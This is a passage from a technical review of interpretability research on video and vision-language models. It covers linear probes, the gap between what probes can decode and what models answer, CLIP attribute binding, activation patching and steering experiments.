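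The most common symbol was the same for all five actions. It covered almost all the archery videos, about 90 per cent of the bowling videos and about 70 per cent of the marching videos. Liu reports that these differences are highly significant, and suggests that the actions share a symbol because the model has learned their common physical structure.

Neither conclusion is secure. The statistical tests treat the 1,568 blocks of each video as independent observations, which Liu acknowledges they are not. There were only nine or ten videos of each action, so the difference between archery and bowling is about one video. The largest difference, between marching and archery, is three videos out of ten against none out of ten, which is not significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21). Archery and bowling also take place in different surroundings, so even a reliable difference might reflect the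 scene.

The shared symbol probably reflects the method more than the model. These videos come from Kinetics, a large collection of human action clips. Assran and colleagues sorted Kinetics clips into 400 categories with 85.1 per cent accuracy, using an attention-based probe on a V-JEPA 2 model of the same size. Eight symbols are too few to capture such distinctions, especially if differences between actions account for only a small part of the variation in the activations.

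### Verbs with different objects

The usual test of verbs is Something-Something v2, whose 174 categories are phrases with blanks, such as "pushing something from left to right". The object varies, so recognising it is not enough to identify the category. Kinetics is a useful comparison, because a single frame showing a swimming pool or a bowling lane often gives the answer away. These are the accuracies, in per cent, that Assran and colleagues and Mur-Labadia and colleagues report for several encoders:

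| Encoder | Trained mainly on | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 50.7 | 83.6 |
| SigLIP2 | images with text | 49.9 | 87.3 |
| Perception Encoder | images with text | 55.4 | 88.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | video | 77.3 | 87.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | video and images | 77.7 | 87.7 |

The image encoders, which process each frame separately, do about as well as the video encoders on Kinetics but 22 to 28 points worse on Something-Something v2. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced the first V-JEPA, had already concluded that image models fall short on tasks that require fine-grained understanding of motion.

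That gap has since narrowed. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report 71.1 per cent for DINOv3, a newer image encoder, which is less than seven points below V-JEPA 2.1. An encoder that processes one frame at a time cannot represent movement between frames, so the classifier must either compare the frames itself or infer the verb from how things look, such as a hand already touching a cup.

The probe for V-JEPA 2 has four transformer layers, the last of which uses attention to combine information from all the blocks of the clip. It could therefore detect that the cup moved to the right from activations that encode only the cup's position at each moment. Its 77.7 per cent accuracy is good evidence that the activations contain information about the verb, but it does not show how much of that information a linear probe could extract.

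Joseph and colleagues trained linear probes on Something-Something v2. Accuracy did not jump a third of the way through the network, as it had for the direction of the ball. They note that the categories might be recognisable from single frames or brief movements, so the model may not need to follow an object throughout the clip to succeed on this test.

The video encoders also had the advantage of training on about 168,000 clips from Something-Something v2, without the labels. Meta roughly tripled these clips' share of training for V-JEPA 2.1. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders they compared were trained on different data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the training method alone.

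### Verbs and nouns in the kitchen

EPIC-Kitchens-100 has separate scores for verbs and nouns. It contains 100 hours of first-person video from 45 kitchens, with 97 verbs and 300 nouns. In the version researchers use to test V-JEPA, the clip stops one second before the action starts, and the classifier has to predict the action. A prediction counts as correct if the right answer is among the classifier's top five. The score is an average over categories, so rare actions count as much as common ones.

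V-JEPA 2.1 scores 64.3 per cent for the verb, 59.9 for the noun and 40.8 for the two together, slightly above V-JEPA 2's 63.6, 57.1 and 39.7. The probe again uses attention to gather information separately for the verb, the noun and the whole action, then passes each result to a linear classifier. The last step is linear, but the attention layers have already selected and transformed the information. *JFAA* (2026), a competition entry built on V-JEPA 2.1, uses the same three-way split, on the grounds that verbs depend mainly on motion and nouns on appearance and scene.

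If the verb and noun classifiers made independent mistakes, both would be right in 0.643 × 0.599 = 38.5 per cent of cases, close to the joint score of 40.8 per cent. But this comparison is much less informative than the similar one for the folding videos, which paired every verb equally often with every object. Only about 12 per cent of the possible verb and noun pairs occur in EPIC-Kitchens (3,568 of 97 × 300 = 29,100), so a joint classifier can use the noun to narrow down the verb. The three scores also average over different sets of categories. And five guesses at the verb and five at the noun allow 25 combinations, while the joint classifier gets only five guesses.

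The kitchen setting also provides a lot of information about what will happen next. In one clip that Assran and colleagues describe, the probe correctly ranked "wash sink" first. Its predictions also included "rinse sponge", which the person was already doing. A classifier that recognised the sink and the sponge could have made both predictions without any information about movement. *TAP-JEPA* (2026), another competition entry, likewise describes hands, objects and the layout of the scene as likely sources of useful evidence.

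Mur-Labadia and colleagues provide a better check on this with Ego4D, another set of first-person videos. The model has to draw a box around the object that the person will touch next, name the object, give the verb and predict the time until contact. They tested image encoders with the same kind of attention-based probe. Each column below gives the average precision, out of 100, when a prediction has to be right about everything listed:

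| Encoder | Box | Box and noun | Box and verb | Box and time | Box, noun and verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (images) | 50.2 | 40.9 | 23.8 | 14.2 | 19.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 45.7 | 34.4 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 50.7 | 39.3 | 25.8 | 20.2 | 20.3 |

The image encoder does slightly better than V-JEPA 2.1 on the noun and only two points worse on the verb. It lags mainly in predicting when the contact will happen. Appearance therefore seems to account for most of what these probes can predict about the verb.

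Ego4D also allows a rough check on whether mistakes about the noun and the verb go together. For V-JEPA 2.1, adding the noun multiplies the box score by 39.3/50.7, and adding the verb multiplies it by 25.8/50.7. If the two were independent, the score for all three would be

50.7 × (39.3/50.7) × (25.8/50.7) = 20.0

The actual score is 20.3. The same calculation gives 16.7 for V-JEPA 2 and 19.4 for DINOv3, also close to their actual scores. Separate codes for verbs and nouns could produce this result, but so could a classifier that nearly always predicted "take". It would be right whenever the verb was "take". If "take" was about equally likely for every noun, the classifier's verb errors would be unrelated to its noun errors.

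### New scenes and new combinations

A probe that has learned what people do at sinks should fail when the same movement happens elsewhere. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 this way in *OnlyAct*, using robot and camera movements instead of verbs. They trained a linear probe on the model's averaged activations for two successive frames to predict the movement between them, such as a command to a robot arm. For most data sets, they tested the probe on new scenes.

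The probe's R², the share of the variation that it explains, averaged 0.347 over 12 data sets and ranged from −0.368 to 0.718. A negative value means that the probe did worse than always giving the average answer. On those data sets, what the probe learned in the training scenes was misleading in the new ones. The activations also contained a lot of information about the scene, since a separate network could partly reconstruct the second frame from them.

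Li and colleagues then trained the encoder further to give similar activations for the same movement pasted onto different backgrounds. The average R² rose to 0.490, and the two negative scores became positive. The original encoder must have received enough information to predict those movements in new scenes, but had not encoded it in a form that a linear probe trained on some scenes could use in others.

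Verb and object decoding needs the same kind of test, on combinations left out of training, which the ordinary scores on Something-Something v2 and EPIC-Kitchens do not provide. A classifier with one output for each verb–noun pair, like the joint classifier in *JFAA*, cannot predict a pair that was missing from its training data. Separate verb and noun classifiers can, as long as the verb and the noun each appear in other training clips.

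The folding videos from the brain-scanning experiment would suit this test well. An experimenter could pass them through V-JEPA 2, train a linear verb probe on six of the nine verb–object pairs and test it on the other three. Running the same test on an image encoder would show how well a probe can recover the verb from separate frames. Filming only some of the clips in a real kitchen would show whether the probe relies on the background.

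Even a perfect score on that test would not show whether a model represents who is acting and who is being acted on, and the current benchmarks do not test this either. In EPIC-Kitchens and Ego4D, the model always has to predict the action of the person wearing the camera. In Something-Something v2, a label such as "pushing something from left to right" does not name the object. A model could do well on all three without representing which of two people in a video is chasing the other.

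## When a model's answers do not reflect what a probe can read

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE don't answer questions, so they have no answers to compare with what a probe decodes. Models that join a vision encoder to a language model can answer questions about a video. If a probe can decode which way an object moved but the model can't answer correctly, the model carries information that it isn't using, at least for that question.

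### From the video to the answer

In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a very large gap of this kind. They mainly studied LLaVA-Video-7B. Its vision encoder turns eight frames of a video into activations, and a small network called the projector converts these into inputs for the language model, which processes them together with the question. The answer comes from a final step that converts the activations at the last input position into a score for every possible next word.

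The simplest test videos show one shape, such as a yellow circle, moving left, right, up or down. There are 1,500 videos for each motion direction, with varied start and end points. The model has to choose between four options that appear in random order. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the motion direction at each stage and tested it on new videos. Chance is 25 per cent:

| Stage | Accuracy (%) |
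|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 99.8 |
| Probe on the projector's output | 96.5 |
| Probe on the video's activations inside the language model | 98.1 |
| Probe at the answer position | 95.3 |
| The model's own answers | 27.6 |

The first two figures are less impressive than they look because LLaVA-Video's encoder processes each frame separately. The probe therefore has to compare frames to detect the movement, which is easy here. If x₁ and x₈ are the circle's horizontal positions in the first and last frames, x₈ − x₁ is a weighted sum that is positive for rightward movement. The figure for the answer position is more informative because the model itself has gathered information from different frames into one list of activations at that position.

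The probe at the answer position was wrong on about 5 per cent of videos, and the model was wrong on about 72 per cent. The probe was therefore right and the model wrong on at least about two thirds of the videos. The errors must arise after the information becomes readable, as they must when brain patterns stay clear on incorrect trials.

### Why the order of the options matters

If "left" were always option A, the motion direction and the correct letter would be the same label, so a probe for one would also be a probe for the other. When the options are shuffled, the correct letter depends on both the motion direction and the order of the options.

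A version with two options shows why this matters. Let d be 1 if the circle moves left and −1 if it moves right. Let o be 1 if "left" is option A and −1 if it is option B. The correct letter is A when d × o = 1 and B when d × o = −1. A linear probe can read the motion direction perfectly from activations that contain d and o as separate numbers. But no weighted sum of d and o gives the correct letter, for the same reason that no linear classifier could decode the verb from the earlier two-activation code. The model's final step also computes a weighted sum for each letter, so some earlier layer has to combine the motion direction with the order of the options. The probe's 95 per cent accuracy doesn't show that any layer does this.

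Lee and colleagues use the term "direction binding gap" for the difference between the probe's accuracy and the model's. The binding that fails here is between a motion direction and an answer, not between a participant and a role.

The model also did poorly when it did not have to match letters to options. It was right 27.8 per cent of the time when the options were the direction words, and 19.7 per cent of the time when it could answer freely, although it only had to write "left" for a circle moving left. Probes at the answer position stayed above 92 per cent accuracy in both cases. The best combination of prompting methods, which printed "left", "right", "up" and "down" along the edges of the frames and asked the model to reason step by step, raised the model's accuracy to only 34.7 per cent.

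A lack of relevant training is a more likely cause. Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91 per cent of the questions in LLaVA-Video's instruction data depend on motion direction.

They found gaps of more than 30 percentage points in all nine models that they probed, which had two to seven billion parameters. These are five of them, in per cent:

| Model | Probe at the answer position | Model's answers |
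|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 77.1 | 28.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 90.5 | 25.6 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.8 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 97.8 | 66.6 |

Lee and colleagues also tested larger models without probing them. Among these, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69.5 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.1 per cent. None of these models is a current frontier model, so the scores can help explain how the gap arises but do not show how well the best models now perceive motion.

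A fairer comparison would train the probe to choose the answer itself, as Zhang (2026) did in *Seen but Unsaid*. The model sees a marked shape in one image and has to find its copy among four labelled shapes in a second image. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41 per cent of the time, while a linear probe at the answer position did so 64 per cent of the time. A gap of 21 percentage points remained after Zhang corrected for the model's preference for particular letters. The activations therefore contained more information about the correct option than the model's answers reflected, and a failure to combine two separate pieces of information does not fully explain the gap.

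Zhang's second task, matching corresponding points on different objects of the same kind, gave a different result. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.8 per cent, about the same as the probe at the answer position (43.3). But a readout from the relevant regions of the two images, at positions inside the language model, scored 16 points higher than that probe. The information was in the model but did not reach the answer position. An experimenter who probed only that position would have missed it. Probing only the image regions would have found the information but could not have distinguished this failure from the one in the first task.

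### What training repaired

Lee and colleagues then trained LLaVA-Video on 100,000 questions about synthetic videos, most of them about movement. They left the vision encoder and the original weights of the language model unchanged and trained only the projector and some small matrices added to the language model. Accuracy on new videos of simple shapes rose from 27.6 to 99.7 per cent.

To see where the improvement came from, they applied the model's final scoring step to the answer position at earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. Before training, this gave the correct letter at about the chance rate at all of these layers. After training, its accuracy rose in the late layers until it matched that of the direction probe. The model had learned to turn motion direction into an answer. Since the encoder had not changed, the necessary information must have been in its output from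 the start. Training shows that this information was usable, but not that the original model was using it.

The repair worked less well on more complex scenes, with cut-outs of real objects or photographic backgrounds. Lee and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal. For each motion direction d, they took the average activations at the answer position for videos moving that way and subtracted the average for all videos of the same kind:

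v_d = mean(h | d) − mean(h)

Here h is the list of activations, and v_d gives the feature direction for, say, leftward movement. In the late layers, v_d pointed almost the same way in every kind of video (with cosine similarities above 0.9), but it was shorter in complex scenes:

| Videos | Accuracy after training (%) | Length of v_d at layer 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shape, synthetic background | 99.7 | 28.9 |
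| Cut-out object, synthetic background | 81.1 | 20.5 |
| Simple shape, photographic background | 75.3 | 18.5 |
| Cut-out object, photographic background | 61.0 | 14.2 |

As a test, they rescaled the activations along v_d to the average size for simple videos and changed nothing else. Accuracy improved by as much as 15.5 points in the hardest scenes. This is direct evidence that the trained model's answers depend on that direction.

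The rescaling result is weaker evidence that the signal was just too faint, because the experimenters used the true motion direction to choose which v_d to rescale along. Suppose the average size for simple videos is 29, and a cluttered video of leftward movement has a value of −3 along the "left" direction, so the model misreads it. Setting the value to 29 corrects the answer, but the experimenter had to know the movement was leftward to choose that direction. Doubling the signal along all the feature directions, without using the label, would turn −3 into −6 and leave the answer wrong.

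Some of this seems to have happened. In the hardest scenes the probe was about 73 per cent accurate, 12.1 points above the model's answers. Rescaling brought the model to about 76.5 per cent, slightly above the probe. Between the simple videos and these scenes, accuracy fell by about 27 points for the probe and 39 for the model. Much of the difficulty with complex scenes is therefore that the motion direction is harder to read, and only part of it is the model's failure to use what is readable.

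Lee and colleagues had more success strengthening the signal earlier. During training, they added a linear layer that predicted the object's movement from the change in the projector's output between successive frames, and they removed it afterwards. Accuracy in the hardest scenes rose from 61.0 to 72.5 per cent. On left–right pushing and pulling in Something-Something v2, where chance is 50 per cent, the original model scored 52.2 per cent. Additional training raised this to 72.0 per cent, and adding the extra objective raised it to 80.7, although the additional training used only synthetic videos.

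The extra objective also helped probes transfer from simple videos to the hardest scenes. A probe trained on the original projector's output for simple videos was right only 28.5 per cent of the time in the hardest scenes. The 96.5 per cent in the first table is therefore a poor guide to accuracy beyond simple videos. With the extra objective, accuracy on the same transfer test was 55.4 per cent.

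Applying that objective at the answer position, where the gap appears, reduced accuracy on the simple videos to 28.5 per cent, from 99.7 without it. Lee and colleagues think the objective interfered with the activations that produce the answer letter. A training objective for making motion direction linearly readable can therefore make the model much worse at answering questions about it.

### What a gap can and cannot show

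The original LLaVA-Video's near-chance answers are good evidence that it did not use motion direction to answer this question, but they do not show that the information had no effect. The model might answer "up" whenever the circle moves left, so that its answers depend on motion direction but are wrong. A table of answers for each direction would show this. The information could also affect other outputs, such as a description of someone throwing a ball.

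Two other studies report related gaps, but they are harder to interpret. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined three models on twelve benchmarks. The researchers could decode the evidence for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. That delay may be normal, since every model has to turn evidence into an answer at some layer. It is more worrying that many answers stayed the same, and still counted as correct, as the researchers progressively blurred the images.

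*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measures how well a probe on a model's vision encoder detects a change to an image, and compares this with how often the model's answer changes. The difference was 66 to 71 percentage points in each of six models. But many changes to an image shouldn't alter the answer to a given question, and the study found the gap mainly in the fifth of cases where answers were least sensitive to the image. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem because a change from left to right always changes the correct answer.

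### Colours and their owners in CLIP

CLIP is a widely used model that matches images with captions. One encoder converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for text. CLIP scores the match by the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which depends only on the angle between them. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP binds attributes to objects. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it had to choose between the correct caption and one that swapped the colours. It chose correctly only slightly more often than chance.

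The researchers then probed each encoder separately. For each kind of object, such as a cube, they trained one linear probe on image embeddings and another on text embeddings to name that object's attribute. These are the accuracies on test data from three sets of computer-generated scenes, in per cent. The last column gives the result of a repair described below:

| Scenes | Chance for probes | Image probe | Text probe | Choosing the caption (chance 50) | After repair |
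|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 12.5 | 96 | 100 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 25 | 99 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 12.5 | 95 | 100 | 50 | 94 |

In PUG:SPAR, an object's attribute depends partly on whether the object is on the left or the right, so a probe could use position to guess the attribute. Koishigarina and colleagues made PUG:SPARE to remove that link, and the image probe still scored 95 per cent.

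They also split the data so that each pairing of attributes and objects appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The pairings are presumably whole scenes, such as a red cube with a blue sphere, because the cube probe could not have learned to answer "red" if training had included no red cubes. The probes may still have relied on a conjunctive code, which would be enough for binding but wouldn't show that "red" has the same pattern in cubes and spheres.

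The listed chance levels are too low a standard, because a probe that could read only which two colours were in the scene would be right half the time. For a better control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to represent all the attributes without tying them to objects. Linear probes on these encoders scored 66 per cent for images and 85 per cent for text, so even they kept some information about which attributes belonged to which object. Probes on CLIP's embeddings scored much higher for images and somewhat higher for text.

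A linear classifier on the image embeddings could also distinguish scenes that had the same colours and shapes but combined them differently. Some scenes contained only green spheres and red cubes, while others also contained one red sphere. The classifier was over 80 per cent accurate, even with 35 objects in the scene. Matching the same images to captions gave chance performance.

How can both embeddings contain the binding while their match ignores it? Here is an invented example with three numbers. The first registers the colours and shapes present, which are the same for both captions. The image encoder puts the binding in the second number, and the text encoder puts it in the third:

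image = (3, 1, 0)

correct caption = (3, 0, 1)

swapped caption = (3, 0, −1)

All three lists have the same length, so we can compare sums of products instead of cosine similarities. Both captions score 3 × 3 = 9. A probe could read the binding from either encoder, but the matching formula multiplies the number that encodes it by zero. If we exchange the second and third numbers in each caption, the correct caption becomes (3, 1, 0) and scores 10, while the swapped caption becomes (3, −1, 0) and scores 8.

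Koishigarina and colleagues' repair does much the same thing. It multiplies the text embedding by a matrix A before the comparison:

score = image · (A × text)

They trained the matrix A, which has about 590,000 numbers compared with CLIP's 428 million weights, on correct and swapped captions and left both encoders unchanged. It raised accuracy to at least 94 per cent on all three sets. The weights of the image and text probes had been nearly unrelated (cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.20) and became much more alike (0.65 to 0.78).

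The improvement was smaller with photographs. On one test of attributes, the repaired model scored 69 per cent, compared with 63 for the original. On another, in which the wrong caption swaps parts of the correct one, it scored 74 per cent, compared with 62 for the original. Fully retraining CLIP with swapped captions gave similar scores of 71 and 75 per cent.

CLIP's training probably explains why the two encoders didn't develop a shared format. They learned to pick out an image's caption from a batch in which the other captions would rarely contain the same words in a different arrangement, so a list of the things in the picture was usually enough. Because the matching formula is known, this is an unusually clear case of information that a probe can read but one particular output doesn't use. Another system built on the image encoder could still use it.

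### The right action, the wrong person

Events are more complex than colours and shapes. In *ActionLens*, Faure, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models questions about people in film clips. In one test, a red box follows one person and a blue box follows another, and the model has to say what the person in the blue box is doing. One of the three wrong options always describes what the person in the red box is doing.

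Their figures for correct answers, and for the share of errors that fell on the other person's action, give this breakdown for five models, in per cent of all answers:

| Model | Right person's action | Other person's action | Either remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 34.0 | 34.3 | 31.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37.9 | 30.0 | 32.1 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 51.7 | 25.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4 | 12.0 | 30.6 |
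| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.7 | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

LLaVA-Video-7B, the main model in the motion experiments, chose the other person's action as often as the right person's. It chose the remaining options less often than chance, so it seems to have picked up something about the actions but not who was doing them. Qwen3.5-27B chose the right person's action almost five times as often as the other person's. On a subset of 250 questions, GPT-5.2 scored 76.0 per cent and people scored 92.4 per cent.

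Some of the answers can be guessed from the wording. Without the video, five models scored between 23 and 43 per cent on this test. The score also depends on how the question identifies the person. InternVL3.5-8B was right 58.7 per cent of the time with boxes on the video, 52.7 per cent with a description such as "leftmost person", and 39.5 per cent with the person's coordinates. Each person's actions are the same in all three versions, so some errors must come from not finding the person rather than from not knowing what that person is doing.

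Faure and colleagues did not probe the models, and low scores alone cannot show whether the binding is absent or present but unused. LLaVA-Video-7B also scored near chance on motion direction, even though a probe could read the answer from its activations. To test for the binding, an experimenter could train a linear probe to name the blue person's action, using pairs of clips in which the two people exchange actions. If the probe succeeded at the answer position, the model would be failing to use the binding. If it succeeded only at earlier stages, the binding would be lost before the answer position. Failure at every stage would suggest that the binding was absent, or present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

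### Agents and patients in language models

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of what to probe also matters. The study examined four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. It compared "the lawyer saved the author" with "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles but changes the grammar, and with "the author saved the lawyer", which keeps the grammar but swaps the roles. In all four models, the activations for the original sentence were more similar to those for the sentence with swapped roles. People rated the sentence with the same roles as more similar to the original.

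A measure of overall similarity could miss a role code that occupies only a few activations, so Denning and colleagues also trained linear classifiers. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving in 12 grammatical structures, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The classifier took the difference between the activations for two sentences and predicted whether the giver and the receiver were the same in both. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, where chance was 50. In the best layer, which was in GPT-2, it varied between 32 and 99.5 per cent depending on which structures were held out.

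This is only moderate evidence that the roles are hard to decode. The probe had to judge whether two sentences match, and a linear classifier can fail at such comparisons, as one did when the options were shuffled. A probe trained to identify the giver in a single sentence might have done better.

Roles were much easier to decode from BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much information each word takes from the others. A classifier using only one head's attention weights between the main words was right 79 per cent of the time on new structures. In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most structures, whatever their grammatical positions. This was the best of 144 heads, so its score may be slightly inflated, but many others also did significantly better than chance. Someone probing only the usual activations would have concluded that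 BERT barely distinguishes the roles.

Denning and colleagues chose not to ask the models who did what, so these scores can't be compared with the models' answers. They also leave open whether the attention heads affect the words that BERT predicts. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests for an effect on performance by switching off neurons that respond selectively to agents. Those neurons contributed to performance in small models but interfered with it in large ones, so a neuron's response to agents did not reliably indicate whether it helped.

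## Testing use by changing the activations

Changing a feature inside a network takes a few lines of code, but the results can be hard to interpret. An edit may fail to change an answer that depends on the feature, or may change one that doesn't.

### Removing, swapping and adding

Let h be the activations for a video of a man folding a chair, and let u be a feature direction of length 1 along which folding and carrying differ. The number h·u is the video's position along that direction. Removal subtracts this part of h and leaves the rest:

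h′ = h − (h·u)u

If h = (5, 5) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 7 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). After this change, every video has position zero along u, so a probe that reads only along u can't distinguish folding from carrying. If the model uses this direction, it should get worse at naming the verb but still name the man and the chair. However, zero is not always neutral. If folding videos lie around 7 and carrying videos around 2, zero looks like an exaggerated case of carrying, so moving every video to the average position along u is safer.

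Swapping takes the position from another video. If s is the list of activations for the man carrying the chair, then

h′ = h + (s·u − h·u)u

With s·u = 2, the example becomes (2, 1), and the model should answer that the man carried the chair. Researchers often replace all the activations at one place in the network, not just the part along one direction, and call this activation patching.

Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction:

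h′ = h + αu

Here α = −5 has the same effect as the swap. But the experimenter can choose any α, including one that takes the activations far beyond those of any real video.

The same edits apply to roles. Suppose u separates "the dog is the agent" from "the man is the agent" in videos of one chasing the other. After removal, the model should still recognise the dog, the man and the chasing, but identify who is chasing whom only at chance. After a swap, it should reverse the two roles and change nothing else.

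The removal test goes back to amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as finding a feature's directions with a linear probe, removing them and measuring how much the model's performance changes. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy need not match the feature's importance to the task.

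### Counting squares and rectangles

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probes and swaps to the same network, a vision transformer trained to count objects. It has 12 layers and represents each patch of an image as a token, a list of 768 activations. An extra token, the CLS token, gathers information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from that token. The images contained one to ten black objects, either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three. The trained network counted the objects correctly in every image, including the test images.

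In the basic experiment, the network answered 2 for an image containing a square and a rectangle, and 1 for an image containing only the square. Huang and Chang then copied tokens from one image into the same layer and position in the other. In the early layers, copying the rectangle's tokens into the second image changed the network's answer for that image to 2, as expected if those tokens mainly represent what is in their own patches.

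Copying the square's token should make no difference, because the square is in both images. In the middle layers, however, it changed the answer from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1 in the other direction. The square's token must by then carry something about the rest of the image. Probes trained to read the total count gave a different picture of which tokens matter:

| Layers | Token | Can a probe read the count? | Does swapping the token change the answer? |
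|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Object | weakly | yes |
| Middle | CLS | yes, over 90% | no |
| Final | Object | yes, over 90% | no |
| Final | CLS | yes | yes |

Swaps with more objects suggest that a middle-layer token carries only part of the count. When the source image had three objects and the other image had only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's tokens raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. With four objects in the source, copying the tokens for the rectangle and one square raised the answer to 3 at some layers, but no combination that Huang and Chang tried raised it to 4. They tested 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern.

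This would explain why the probes did poorly in the middle layers. Each probe received one token per image, whereas the network can add up small contributions from several tokens. The probes also had only 750 training images and 769 weights for each possible count, so they could fit almost any labelling, and some of their errors on new images may be due to too little training data.

The final-layer result is the clearest case of decodable information without an effect, though the network's design partly explains it. After the last attention step, the object tokens can't affect the answer, even if a probe can still decode information from them. The middle-layer CLS result is more ambiguous. Later layers keep adding information to the CLS token from the object tokens, which the swap left unchanged, and this could outweigh the count that Huang and Chang copied in. They suggest a similar explanation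 but call it preliminary.

### Steering physics in video models

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change whether a 12-layer VideoMAE model treats an event as physically possible. The videos came from IntPhys, a set of computer-generated scenes in which, for example, an object may vanish or pass through another. Alam trained a linear probe at each layer to tell possible from impossible events. The best probe, at layer 5, was right 70.1 per cent of the time, but the probe at layer 0 was almost as accurate, at 69.8 per cent.

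Alam then added a multiple of the layer-5 probe's direction to the activations for 72 test videos. With α = 5, the probe classified every video as impossible, and with α = −5 it classified every video as possible. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is "directly steerable". But the only judge of the outcome was the probe whose weights had supplied the direction. For a probe with weights w, steering along u = w/‖w‖ changes the score to

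w·(h + αu) + b = w·h + b + α‖w‖

A large enough α therefore makes the probe output whichever label the experimenter chooses, even if the rest of the network does not use the direction at all. The same would happen with a probe trained on meaningless labels.

A test of different layers has the same weakness. Adding the direction at any layer from 0 to 5 changed the probe's predictions, while adding it at layers 6 to 11 changed none. The probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layer 6, so the later edits couldn't have affected it. The result therefore doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the effect is localised in the early and middle layers. The early-layer results do show that the change partly persists through later layers. When Alam added the direction at layer 0, the resulting change at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.38 with the intended direction. VideoMAE's decoder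 could provide a real test by showing whether steering changes the reconstructed video, but Alam leaves that for future work.

Joseph and colleagues used a stricter probe test when they steered motion direction in V-JEPA 2. They built the edit from probes trained on one set of videos and tested it with a new probe trained on another set. At layer 8, the average difference between the target angle and the angle decoded by the new probe fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees when they steered along about 20 directions in activation space. With one to five directions, it stayed above 50 degrees. This is good evidence that the edit changed the motion direction in a form that other probes can decode. It doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 itself uses that information, which would require looking at what the model predicts for the hidden parts of the clip.

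Models that generate video avoid this problem because the outcome is visible. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) steered the motion of a rolling ball in three such models. The experimenters kept the starting noise fixed and used only cases in which the ball would normally roll left. They pushed the activations along a probe's "right" direction during the early, noisiest steps of generation, and counted how often the ball rolled right. The push reversed the ball's motion in all three models. Since nothing else had changed, the edit must have caused each reversal. The control was a push towards "left", which should not reverse the motion. Pushing the activations in a random direction would be a useful second control, because the leftward push favours the motion already expected and so can't show how easily other disturbances would reverse it.

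### Robots that carry out another task

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their behaviour is easy to observe, which makes them good subjects for interventions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested five of them, mainly in simulation.

Linear probes trained to predict the robot's movements from the activations explained 97 to 98 per cent of the variation. Removing the probes' directions necessarily reduced this to about zero, and the robot then failed at its tasks. So the model apparently relied on something in those directions. But a robot can fail for many reasons, and in two of the models, switching off any single layer of the network that produces movements also reduced success to zero. A more specific test would remove only the direction for sideways movement and check whether the arm could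 still lift and grip.

The written instruction was even easier to decode, with over 99 per cent accuracy for the type of instruction, but it often had little effect on what the models did. When Grant and colleagues told a model called π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Whether a model used the instruction depended on the scene. On tasks where the scene made the goal fairly clear, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96 per cent of the time without an instruction. Where the same scene allowed several goals, its success rate fell from 98 per cent with the instruction to 12 per cent without it.

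Grant and colleagues also swapped whole sets of activations. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then inserted them while the model was processing a different scene and instruction. They did this in two layers of the "action expert", the part of the model that produces movements. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 attempts, the robot's movements resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the task it was supposed to do. With random activations of the same size, the figure was about half, as expected by chance. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52 and 57 per cent.

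On a real robot arm, the swap produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts with one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. Without the swap, the arm never did the recorded task in 49 attempts, and with random activations it did so once in 48. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The arm went to the old position all 50 times, even when nothing was there. The activations therefore seem to have specified a path to a particular place rather than a general instruction such as "pick up the toy", which the first result alone could not have shown.

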